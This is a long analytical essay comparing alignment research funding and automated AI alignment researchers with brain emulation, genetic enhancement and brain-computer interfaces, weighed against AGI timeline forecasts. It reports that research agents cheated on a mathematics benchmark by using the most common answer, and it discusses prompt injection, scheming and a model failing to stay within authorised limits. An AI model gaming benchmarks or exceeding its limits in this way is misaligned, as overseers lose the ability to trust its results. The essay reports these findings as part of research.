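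The AI companies' own share is uncertain. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) compared the companies' safety staff with their total workforce. According to Mentat, a website that discusses the column, Olson counted 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define a safety role, so the total may mix alignment researchers with content moderators and policy staff. Safety staffing also differs widely between companies, with about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The two counts overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

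### What philanthropists and governments spend

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The total for 2026 should exceed $1 billion.

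Only part of this money pays for alignment research. Longterm Wiki cites an outside analysis that found $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024, a sixth of Coefficient's total for that year. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million, leaving about $9 million for everything else. The analysis may have missed unrecorded grants, and the balance has since changed. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. Coefficient has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their developers.

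The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn finances, is much smaller. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it gave $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Most of this money goes towards reducing existential risk from AI, which includes campaigns to restrict AI as well as research.

The UK government runs a dedicated alignment research programme through its AI Security Institute. The programme began with a fund of just over £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. That total includes about £5.6 million from OpenAI, so it is not all government money. It is also not a yearly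 figure, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| SFF | $35 million | $20–40 million planned | Mostly existential risk from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
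| UK Alignment Project | Over £15 million at launch | Over £27 million in total by February | Alignment research grants, partly paid for by companies |
| All funders in the bulletin | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion expected | AI safety of every kind, with some double counting |

The last row is the sum of the bulletin's entries, many of which are guesses. For example, the bulletin lists $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, but the foundation's programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

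### The cost of a researcher-year

Philanthropists gave $550 million in 2025, or $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the headcount. The headcount includes company employees, whom philanthropists don't pay, which lowers the per-person figure. Some of the money goes on computing, security and training, which raises it.

Two narrower figures help to check it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. That covers little besides the researcher's time, and a well-funded organisation also needs managers, engineers and a lot of computing. Resolution's grant, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to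 have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. The announcement gives no end date, so the table is based on an assumed average of 50 people over three years.

| Basis | Money | Person-years | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in Chen and colleagues' study | $300,000 | 1 | $300,000 |
| All philanthropic AI safety money in 2025 | $550 million | 1,100 | $500,000 |
| Resolution, base grant only | $108 million | 150 | $720,000 |
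| Resolution, whole grant | $160 million | 150 | $1.07 million |

A reasonable working figure is therefore $500,000 to $1 million per person. For 600 to 1,200 people, that makes $300 million to $1.2 billion for technical safety in 2025, including the companies. If all 373 people in Olson's count worked on technical safety, the companies' part would be roughly $190–370 million. That part could easily be higher, since Resolution says it cannot match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. These figures exclude the cost of applying alignment methods each time a company trains a large model.

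Even the low end of the range for alignment research is ten times the estimate for brain emulation. But funding is now growing much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, while 21% annual growth would raise the number of researchers by less than half over the same period. Some of the new grants cover several years, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, Resolution describes experienced founders as a bottleneck, and Coefficient says its own staff shortage is the main limit on its grant-making. Both shortages take time to fix, however much money is available.

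### From a research question to a measured result

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, with many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements. The researchers scored each training method by

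performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (best possible student − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy and the best possible student has trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible student 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, write code and run experiments by themselves. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model use. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the two researchers' time would have cost $16,800, so the agents achieved about four times the improvement for a similar sum.

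The result came quickly in the laboratory but had no measurable effect on a real product. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only half a point, too little to rule out chance. They suspect their implementation was at fault. The agents also cheated. In the mathematics test, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without solving the intended problem.

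Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced that work in April. By August, Chen and colleagues had extended the approach to ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into helping with something harmful).

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 started from a review of published methods. Each agent chose a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. Another AI model then checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared its score with the other agents. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

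Each score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to get a good score. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

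Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems that the audit doesn't measure.

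### What the human comparison says about cost

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

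Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the research team then implemented, while the agents could learn from around 150 scored attempts at each failure. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winning attempt look somewhat better than it is. The strongest alignment researchers, who mostly work at the leading companies, might have done better than the people in this study.

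In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. That compares the agents' best methods with typical human ones. The agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human. That is a ratio of almost 40, but the difference in cost per result is much smaller:

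agents: 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960 per failure

humans: 30 ideas × 8 hours × $150 ÷ 7 failures ≈ $5,100 per failure

Both figures are upper limits, because some agents stopped early and some people may have finished sooner. The $4 covers only the use of the Claude model, not the chips for training. The earlier experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour with computing included, which would bring the agents to $5,280 per failure. So the agents might be about five times cheaper than the humans or no cheaper. But they tested about 150 methods per failure, while the humans supplied about four untested ideas. A funder can also run more agents next week, but finding another 28 experienced researchers takes much longer.

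People still had to choose the failures and validate the benchmarks, and checking the agents' work also takes time. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, and reports that people who read the logs often got the wrong impression. As experiments get cheaper, deciding what to measure and whether to believe the results will make up more of the cost of a reliable result.

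### Steady gains or a threshold?

Whether results like these reduce the danger from advanced AI depends on what the problem is like. One view is that alignment consists of many separate faults. Each one that researchers fix makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, and later money buys less because the easiest fixes come first. If x is the amount of useful research done so far, the remaining risk might follow

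risk = R₀ × e^(−x/k)

where R₀ is the risk without any research and k sets how quickly it falls. The other view is that there is a hard core, such as ensuring that a system far smarter than people has the goals they intended. The risk would then stay near R₀ until someone solved the core, and most earlier work would turn out to have been wasted.

The results on the ten failures suggest that steady gains are possible, since modest sums bought measurable improvements that carried over to larger models. But such gains may run out. Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of a model. The agents closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but the change on two related benchmarks was −12% and +2%. Using several benchmarks helped, but the gains still levelled off. In a separate audit for prompt injection,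 a mid-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winning method. The researchers treat this as an open question because they audited so few methods. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any leading model would receive.

Resolution gives the threshold view a more technical basis. Its founders say AI companies mostly react to faults they have observed, using methods that work but give no principled reason to expect success in new situations. They want evidence that a model's good behaviour in tests will continue when it works unsupervised for long periods. One idea is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough data and training. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to work on several approaches,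 "all of which could fail", and knows of none that is likely to succeed alone.

Suppose a leading developer held back a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. That would fit both views. The tests would have found the fault before public release, as the steady-improvement view expects, but a very well-funded developer would have failed to make a new model reliably obey a basic restriction. The eventual fix would be more informative. Ordinary retraining that also held up in later models would support the first view, whereas needing a new fix for each more capable model would support the second.

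The threshold view does not make small donations worthless, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the necessary spending is somewhere between $1 billion and $100 billion, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to reach it. The chance for each doubling is

ln 2 ÷ ln 100 ≈ 15%.

Raising spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would have a 15% chance of solving the problem. Raising it from $50 billion to $100 billion would have the same chance but cost 50 times as much. The range is invented, but the example shows that a donor can have good reason to give even if most of the money probably achieves nothing. Partial results may also combine. Resolution hopes that a theory of how neural networks learn could make an incomplete method of supervision work. If so, the threshold would be lower than it looks from either field alone.

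All this assumes that a lack of money is holding alignment research back. If solving the core of the problem requires an idea that none of the current researchers could have, increasing their budgets a hundredfold might not help.

### Can AI systems solve the hard part?

Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans because they think the core of the alignment problem is too hard for the people now working on it. The usual reply is that AI systems will do most of the research. They already cost only a few dollars an hour, whereas an emulated researcher would cost about $40,000 an hour by the earlier estimate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using them for a huge amount of experimental work, including testing ways to supervise other models and to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real goals. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision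 would let researchers train AI systems for problems whose answers nobody can check.

Such problems are the main difficulty. The experiments above used a benchmark to measure whether an idea had worked. No benchmark can show that a superintelligence will remain safe, so someone has to judge arguments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect undetected errors in this work, even from systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training an agent to satisfy reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent's mistakes may also be unlike human ones, or occur in arguments that nobody can follow. And copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws. If ten independent reviewers each missed a flaw 10% of the time, they would almost never all miss it, but ten copies of the same reviewer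 might all miss it.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote that paper, leads Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation. He and his co-founders reason that if AGI is possible, automated alignment research must be possible too, though perhaps not before AI systems become misaligned. They hope theory will help catch mistakes, because a proposed idea has to survive both a mathematical argument and an experiment. They are not confident that this will work in time.

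The reply also has a gap, because if the best human researchers cannot solve the core problem, AI systems of similar ability might not solve it either. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises this possibility for "human-level" systems. A million of them could try many more ideas, which would help unless the problem needs better thinking than any human can do. In that case the AI systems would have to be smarter than people, and people would have to trust them before knowing how to align them. Smarter humans would avoid that circularity. This is the strongest argument for enhancement, but it assumes that more researchers cannot make up for a lack of smarter ones.

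There is little evidence so far on whether AI agents can come up with new ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy were refinements of the same published technique. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they seem able to choose a sensible direction on well-studied problems. When the researchers made them propose more original methods, the winning method did much better than the usual approach in an audit of power seeking but worse in an audit of sycophancy. None of these problems required a new theory of how minds form goals.

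### How much might be enough

Resolution has a fundraising target but no estimate of what solving alignment would cost. It set out to raise $100–150 million and hopes for at least ten times as much, or $1 billion or more, if its early work succeeds. That money would let one organisation explore several approaches, any of which might fail.

Historical comparisons barely narrow the range. In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author gives as extremes the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and Newton's law of gravitation, which took one. The author thinks past projects show that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, but used ChatGPT to estimate the size of those projects. At $500,000 to $1 million each, 2,000 to 5,000 people would cost $1–5 billion a year. Ten years of that would cost $10–50 billion, about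 the same as Schons's central estimate for a human brain emulation. The comparison gives no reason to think ten years is the right length, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within the next few years.

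## How likely each route is to deliver before human-level AI

Alignment research can fix some faults in AI systems within months, while brain emulation, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces will probably take decades. The dates in the table mark when each route starts to produce useful work, such as the year an enhanced person becomes a researcher. Making AI safer would take further time after that.

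| Route | Developing the method | Each person or copy | Earliest useful work | Central guess | Serial time | How well founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more | $4–100 billion for a scan, then $40,000 an hour | Mid-2040s | 2050s or later | A fly or fish, then a mouse, then a person | Poor: scaled up from flies and small blocks of tissue |
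| Embryo selection | Already on sale | $55,000–150,000 per couple | About 2043 | Late 2040s | 15–25 years of growing up | Good for prices, fair for the small gains |
| Strong genetic enhancement | At least several hundred million dollars | About $250,000 | 2050 | Around 2060 | Trials, then 15–25 years of growing up | Poor: no method works in people yet |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Probably several billion dollars | Unknown | 2030s, if existing devices have nearly enough connections | 2050s | Years of trials, then learning to use the device | Very poor: no device has made a healthy person think better |
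| Alignment research | $300 million to $1.2 billion a year | $500,000–1 million per researcher-year | Within months, for known faults | No agreed date for the hardest problems | Little for known faults, unknown for the rest | Good for yearly spending, poor for the total needed |

The emulation dates could easily slip. Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s but calls that optimistic, so the 2050s seem a fairer guess. His schedule has a mouse emulation in the 2030s, which requires a complete map of a mouse brain. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, researchers expect that map to take another 10 to 15 years, which would leave little or none of the 2030s for the emulation. The price of a scan is also unlikely to fall quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, but mapping a human brain at that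 price would still cost $86 billion.

BCIs have the widest range of dates. Their central guess is no earlier than the one for enhanced children, even though BCI users would already be adults. TsviBT explains why in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), where "reprogenetics" means genetic enhancement before birth. An experimenter who tried a device on a volunteer might wait a year for a single data point on whether it worked, whereas geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, which makes small gains hard to detect. Animal tests can show that an implant is safe but not that it improves abstract reasoning.

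TsviBT therefore expects adult enhancement to take decades unless someone funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which case he would probably switch to it himself. He argues persuasively that adult experiments are slow. But he also thinks strong genetic enhancement could skip the equivalent test, which is doubtful for genomes so far outside the normal range.

### A table of made-up numbers

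TsviBT published a similar comparison in 2024, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which opens with what he calls a "table of made-up numbers". The joking label is a useful warning, because a guess looks as solid as a measurement when both are in a table. For example, his notes on the methods include both a published result for the share of IQ differences that a genetic score explains and his own guess at the number of connections a brain implant would need.

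Invented numbers are still useful because whoever invents them has to commit to a ranking, which others can then dispute. One reader objected that emulation looked closer than TsviBT's table indicated, citing a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

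Even if every duration in the table above were wrong by a factor of two, alignment research would still be the fastest route. But it would be unclear whether brain implants or enhanced children would come first, so a funder should not choose between those two based on their central dates.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Whether a route is ready in time depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasters often mean different things by "AGI". Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, counts this among 14 common mistakes, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Another is to quote someone's central estimate without the error bars.

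The forecasts used here come from three sources. The AI Futures Project is a small research group that models AI progress. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its 2026 results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

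| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a form of the Turing test and several other tests, including an old Atari game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
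| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a longer Turing test, does well on academic and programming tests, and can assemble a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |

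The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date earlier, from late 2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again. But his milestone covers only software engineering, and AI could reach that milestone years before it can do nearly all human cognitive work.

The expert forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which had a median estimated probability of 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and AGI does not become more likely than not until after 2050. However, the institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

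The second Metaculus forecast puts AGI about 6 years away, and the expert forecast puts it about 24 years away. Comparing the two is a convenient way to work out how much the disagreement matters.

### The chance of being in time

A route is in time if it finishes before AGI arrives. To calculate the chance of that, take each year in which the route might finish, multiply the chance that it finishes then by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, and add up the results:

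chance of being in time = Σ P(route finishes in year t) × S(t)

S(t), the survival probability, is the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years. If the route might never work, its finishing probabilities add up to less than 1.

The simplest assumption about AGI is a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same if it has not arrived already. The survival probability then halves over every period as long as the median:

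S(t) = e^(−ht) = 2^(−t/m)

where h is the hazard rate and m is the median number of years until AGI. If the median is 6 years, a route that takes exactly 20 years is in time with probability 2^(−20/6) ≈ 0.10, and a five-year route with probability 2^(−5/6) ≈ 0.56. If the median is 24 years, the 20-year route also has a probability of 0.56, because 20 is the same fraction of 24 as 5 is of 6.

Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should average the probabilities, which gives the 20-year route a probability of 0.33. About 85% of that comes from the long-timeline view (0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.10)). Averaging the medians instead would give a median of 15 years and a probability of 0.40, which is too high.

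| Years needed | Example | AGI median 6 years | AGI median 24 years | Even mixture | Share from the 24-year view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fix for a known alignment fault | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 5 | A five-year alignment project | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 61% |
| 20 | A child from embryo selection starts research | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 85% |
| 24 | The first strongly enhanced children start research, on a fast schedule | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 89% |
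| 30 | An emulation or enhancing implant in the mid-2050s | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 93% |
| 42 | Strongly enhanced children on a slow schedule | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 97% |

These probabilities estimate whether each route would be ready in time, not whether it would work. If strong genetic enhancement had only an even chance of ever working, its probability would fall from 0.28 to 0.14. Similarly, a five-year alignment project might finish on time and still fail to solve the hardest problems.

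The expert panel gave a 20% chance of no AGI this century, which makes slow routes look somewhat better. If the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, the chance of no AGI within 24 years, S(24), rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With a constant hazard rate fitted to that figure, a route that takes 20 years has a 0.65 chance of delivering before AGI, up from 0.56.

An uncertain schedule also helps. Suppose a route is equally likely to take 10 years or 30. The average is still 20, but with AGI's median at 6 years, the chance of being in time is

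(0.31 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.17

instead of 0.10. Finishing ten years early adds much more than finishing ten years late takes away. Putting only the central date into the formula would therefore undervalue a route with a small chance of a quick breakthrough, as BCIs may have.

TsviBT (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, used the same method to ask what a faster enhancement programme would achieve. His model assumes that enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment until 20 years after the enhancement method exists. They then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, averaging two years each, so the whole process takes 40 years on average.

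If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 raises the chance of finishing first by 2.3 percentage points, from about 8% to just over 10%. If the annual chance is 3%, having it in 10 years instead of 15 adds 3.1 points. TsviBT treats these figures as reductions in the risk of disaster, but only on the assumptions that the enhanced researchers would eventually succeed and that AGI would otherwise certainly be ruinous. He advises readers who doubt either assumption to scale the numbers down.

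The research stage greatly affects the chances in the table above. Adding 20 years of research to the fast schedule for strong enhancement would cut its chance of delivering before human-level AI from 0.28 to 0.14 under the even mixture.

### What changes if the hazard varies

Nobody expects the hazard rate to stay exactly constant. It could rise as AI systems take over more of AI research, or fall if developers run out of money, data or easy improvements. For a route of fixed length, what matters is the total hazard before it finishes. Suppose AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years and a 3% chance in each of the ten after that. Then

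S(20) = 0.88^10 × 0.97^10 ≈ 0.21

and swapping the two decades gives the same answer. But a five-year route has a chance of 0.53 if the dangerous decade comes first and 0.86 if it comes second. A funder choosing among alignment projects therefore needs to know when the danger peaks, whereas for a child conceived today it matters very little which decade is worse.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is also enough on its own to make the yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, fall over time. Under the even mixture, that chance starts at about 7%. If 20 years passed without AGI, the six-year view would look much less plausible, and the chance would be about 4% a year.

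The deadline might also come somewhat after AGI. McCaleb allowed two or three years between AGI and the loss of human control. With the six-year median, three extra years would raise the 20-year route's chance of delivering in time from 0.10 to 0.14. That gain is worthwhile, but three years is far less than the time genetically enhanced children would need to grow up.

### How AI progress could speed up each route

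TsviBT assumes for simplicity that a programme's schedule doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But the two are linked, because the progress that brings AGI closer should also speed up other research. If AGI arrives sooner, a programme will therefore have less time but probably more help from AI.

Faster research from AI helps a route less when more of its time goes to steps that can't be sped up, such as waiting for children to grow up. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research and the median time to AGI is 6 years. A 20-year route consisting entirely of research would then take 10 years, and its chance of delivering before AGI would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. If 15 of the 20 years were spent waiting for children to grow up, AI would save only 2.5 years, and the chance would rise to 0.13.

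Genetic enhancement is close to the second case. AI could improve predictions from DNA and help biologists plan stem-cell experiments, many of which give results quickly. This might shorten the research stage by years, but it would not make children grow up faster.

AI could help to design BCI electrodes and interpret brain signals, but a user's brain would still need time to adapt, and doctors would still have to watch for damage that develops slowly. TsviBT suspects that people might need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that an enhanced brain made possible. If so, the benefits of even a perfect device would be slow to appear.

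Advanced AI would help brain emulation much more with software than with laboratory work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that advanced AI would make tracing and proofreading essentially free. AI could also reduce the number of laboratory experiments by choosing the most informative ones, but each experiment would still involve growing, treating and imaging real cells. Molecular simulations have more room to improve, because better algorithms could both make each one cheaper and reduce the number needed. However, simulations are so much more expensive than experiments today that the improvement would have to be enormous to make them competitive.

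Alignment research gains the most from AI automation, since most of it happens on computers and AI agents already do some of it. People still have to judge the results, and that work will shrink more slowly than the rest.

Work on emulation could also bring AGI closer. Shulman worried that learning how parts of the brain compute, such as the columns of neurons in the cortex, might let developers build brain-inspired AGI before anyone had emulated a particular person. The 2026 memo describes this effect as negligible and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average. That estimate is less reassuring about rare results than about typical ones, because a one-in-1,800 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years would also average out at about one day.

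### Do genetic methods matter only on long timelines?

Shulman made the central argument against slow routes in March 2023, in his reply to McCaleb. He agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if enough people had it before AGI. But genetic engineering would take decades, so he thought it relevant only to people betting on long AI timelines. He also expected little from BCIs, partly because large gains are hard to achieve once a brain has developed. He thought the speed of people's thinking limited them more than the speed at which they could exchange information with a machine.

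Shulman also explained that once AI systems were rapidly improving AI, enhanced people could keep up for a few weeks or months at most, because their brains would stay much the same. Their main contribution would have to come earlier, through better decisions such as successfully aligning the first AGI systems. This makes the formula's sharp deadline more realistic than it may look. An enhanced generation that started work five years after AGI would probably be too late to make that contribution.

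TsviBT accepts much of this, writing that genetic enhancement is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But he rejects being confident that AGI will come that soon, and he defines confident as assigning a probability of more than 80%.

He thinks people who are that confident rely mainly on the observations that AI capabilities have risen quickly and that AI now helps with AI research. He attributes most of the rise to training on huge amounts of human work, which lets systems copy skills that people developed. He argues that these systems still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and are worse at inventing good concepts. He also thinks coding speed never limited the most important parts of AI research. If he is right, Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

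A commenter on the post disputed the claim about copying. In reinforcement learning, a system tries to solve tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so it can acquire skills that the people who wrote the tasks never had. The commenter expected the models of 2031 to be able to write suitable tasks for their successors, which would start a slow process of AI systems building better ones without human help. TsviBT found parts of this plausible but expected such a process to hit many plateaus. The commenter is more convincing about where new skills can come from. But nobody knows how long the process would take to produce AGI, which TsviBT roughly defines as a system that could outpace all human researchers.

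Like TsviBT, Ord thinks AGI might take longer. He told Wiblin (2026), in an interview recorded in July, that it could easily be more than a decade away. In a separate essay, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. This supports using a mixture of forecasts, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally.

TsviBT adds that enhancement has some value even on short timelines. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, solving the problem in 40 years instead of 50 reduces the risk by

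0.9^40 − 0.9^50 ≈ 1 percentage point,

and with a 5% annual chance the reduction is about 5 points. The 10% case is almost exactly the view he calls overconfident, since it gives AGI a 79% chance of arriving within 15 years. So the calculation does not depend on winning the argument about timelines.

The estimated benefit depends on the assumption of a constant hazard rate. At 10% a year, there is a 1.5% chance that AGI has not arrived after 40 years, and the whole benefit comes from that 1.5%. Few people can say whether their probability of AGI arriving after 2066 is 0.1%, 1.5% or 5%, and the programme's value is proportional to that probability. Someone certain that AGI will arrive by 2060 would expect no benefit from a solution in 2066.

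In the formula, Shulman and TsviBT disagree mainly about S(t) beyond 20 years. Strong enhancement takes 24 years on the fast schedule. Its chance of arriving before AGI is 8% if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and 50% using the expert panel's median. This sixfold difference is larger than any improvement a better-run laboratory could make on the same schedule, so evidence about AI progress should change a funder's view of genetic enhancement more than most news from genetics.

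### Emulation after AGI

Emulation that arrived after AGI might still matter if people kept control of the first AGI systems for long enough. Shulman thought it was a relatively promising thing to try with early AGI, because engineers could keep improving emulated people in ways that ordinary brains don't allow.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long this would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI would remove most of the delays in software and planning, which would leave three stages of mostly physical work:

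| Stage | Time after AGI |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages have to happen largely in this order, for the same reasons as before AGI. How long the first stage takes depends mainly on how many batches of neurons researchers have to grow. They would need at least two, one to work out the rules and another to check them. They would need three or four if simulations could not replace most of the experiments.

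The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic minimum is about six months, and its realistic estimate is more than a year. The minimum assumes that simulations largely work, that every step succeeds the first time and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment to speed up the final scan. A careful team might also insist on emulating a monkey first. The memo's opening summary is more pessimistic than these estimates and suggests that emulation would probably come several years after AGI.

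The same formula gives the probability that emulation would still arrive in time after such a delay. Suppose the risk of losing control is constant after AGI, and the median time until control is lost is one year. An emulation that took 7 months would be in time with probability 0.67, and one that took 20 months with probability 0.31. If AI systems improved so quickly that the median fell to three months, the probabilities would be 0.20 and 0.01. Emulation after AGI is therefore a realistic plan only if developers can hold back more powerful systems for a year or more while technicians finish the work on tissue.

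## Models of when to spend

A route that starts today has the best chance of finishing before AGI, but a funder can save some money for later. Invested money grows, and in ten years people may know much more about which research is useful. The risk is that AGI arrives before the funder spends the money.

Several people have modelled when to spend, but mainly for alignment research and political influence, which can produce results fairly quickly. Their models need an extra term before they apply to a programme that takes decades.

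### Five effects of timing

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to postpone work on a distant danger and four reasons to start early.

The reason to postpone spending is nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about it, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk or on a part that others would have solved anyway. They also lack tools that later researchers will have. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. For brain emulation, paying people to proofread neurons would be a waste if AI can soon do it almost for free. An alignment researcher might fix a fault that disappears with the next training method, and an engineer might spend years on an implant with far too few connections. Genetic enhancement carries a similar risk because a child's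 genome is fixed at conception and can't benefit from later improvements in prediction. But DNA and test results collected now would be useful for every genetic method.

Course setting, or finding out that a programme is heading the wrong way, is worth more the earlier it happens. For emulation, this means testing, before anyone pays billions for a scan, whether a neuron's behaviour can be predicted from its shape and proteins. For genetic enhancement, a one-year trial of chromosome selection would serve the same purpose. For BCIs, the obvious experiment is to test whether a link between brain areas helps anyone to reason. Alignment funders would benefit most from learning whether safety comes from many separate fixes or from solving one hard problem.

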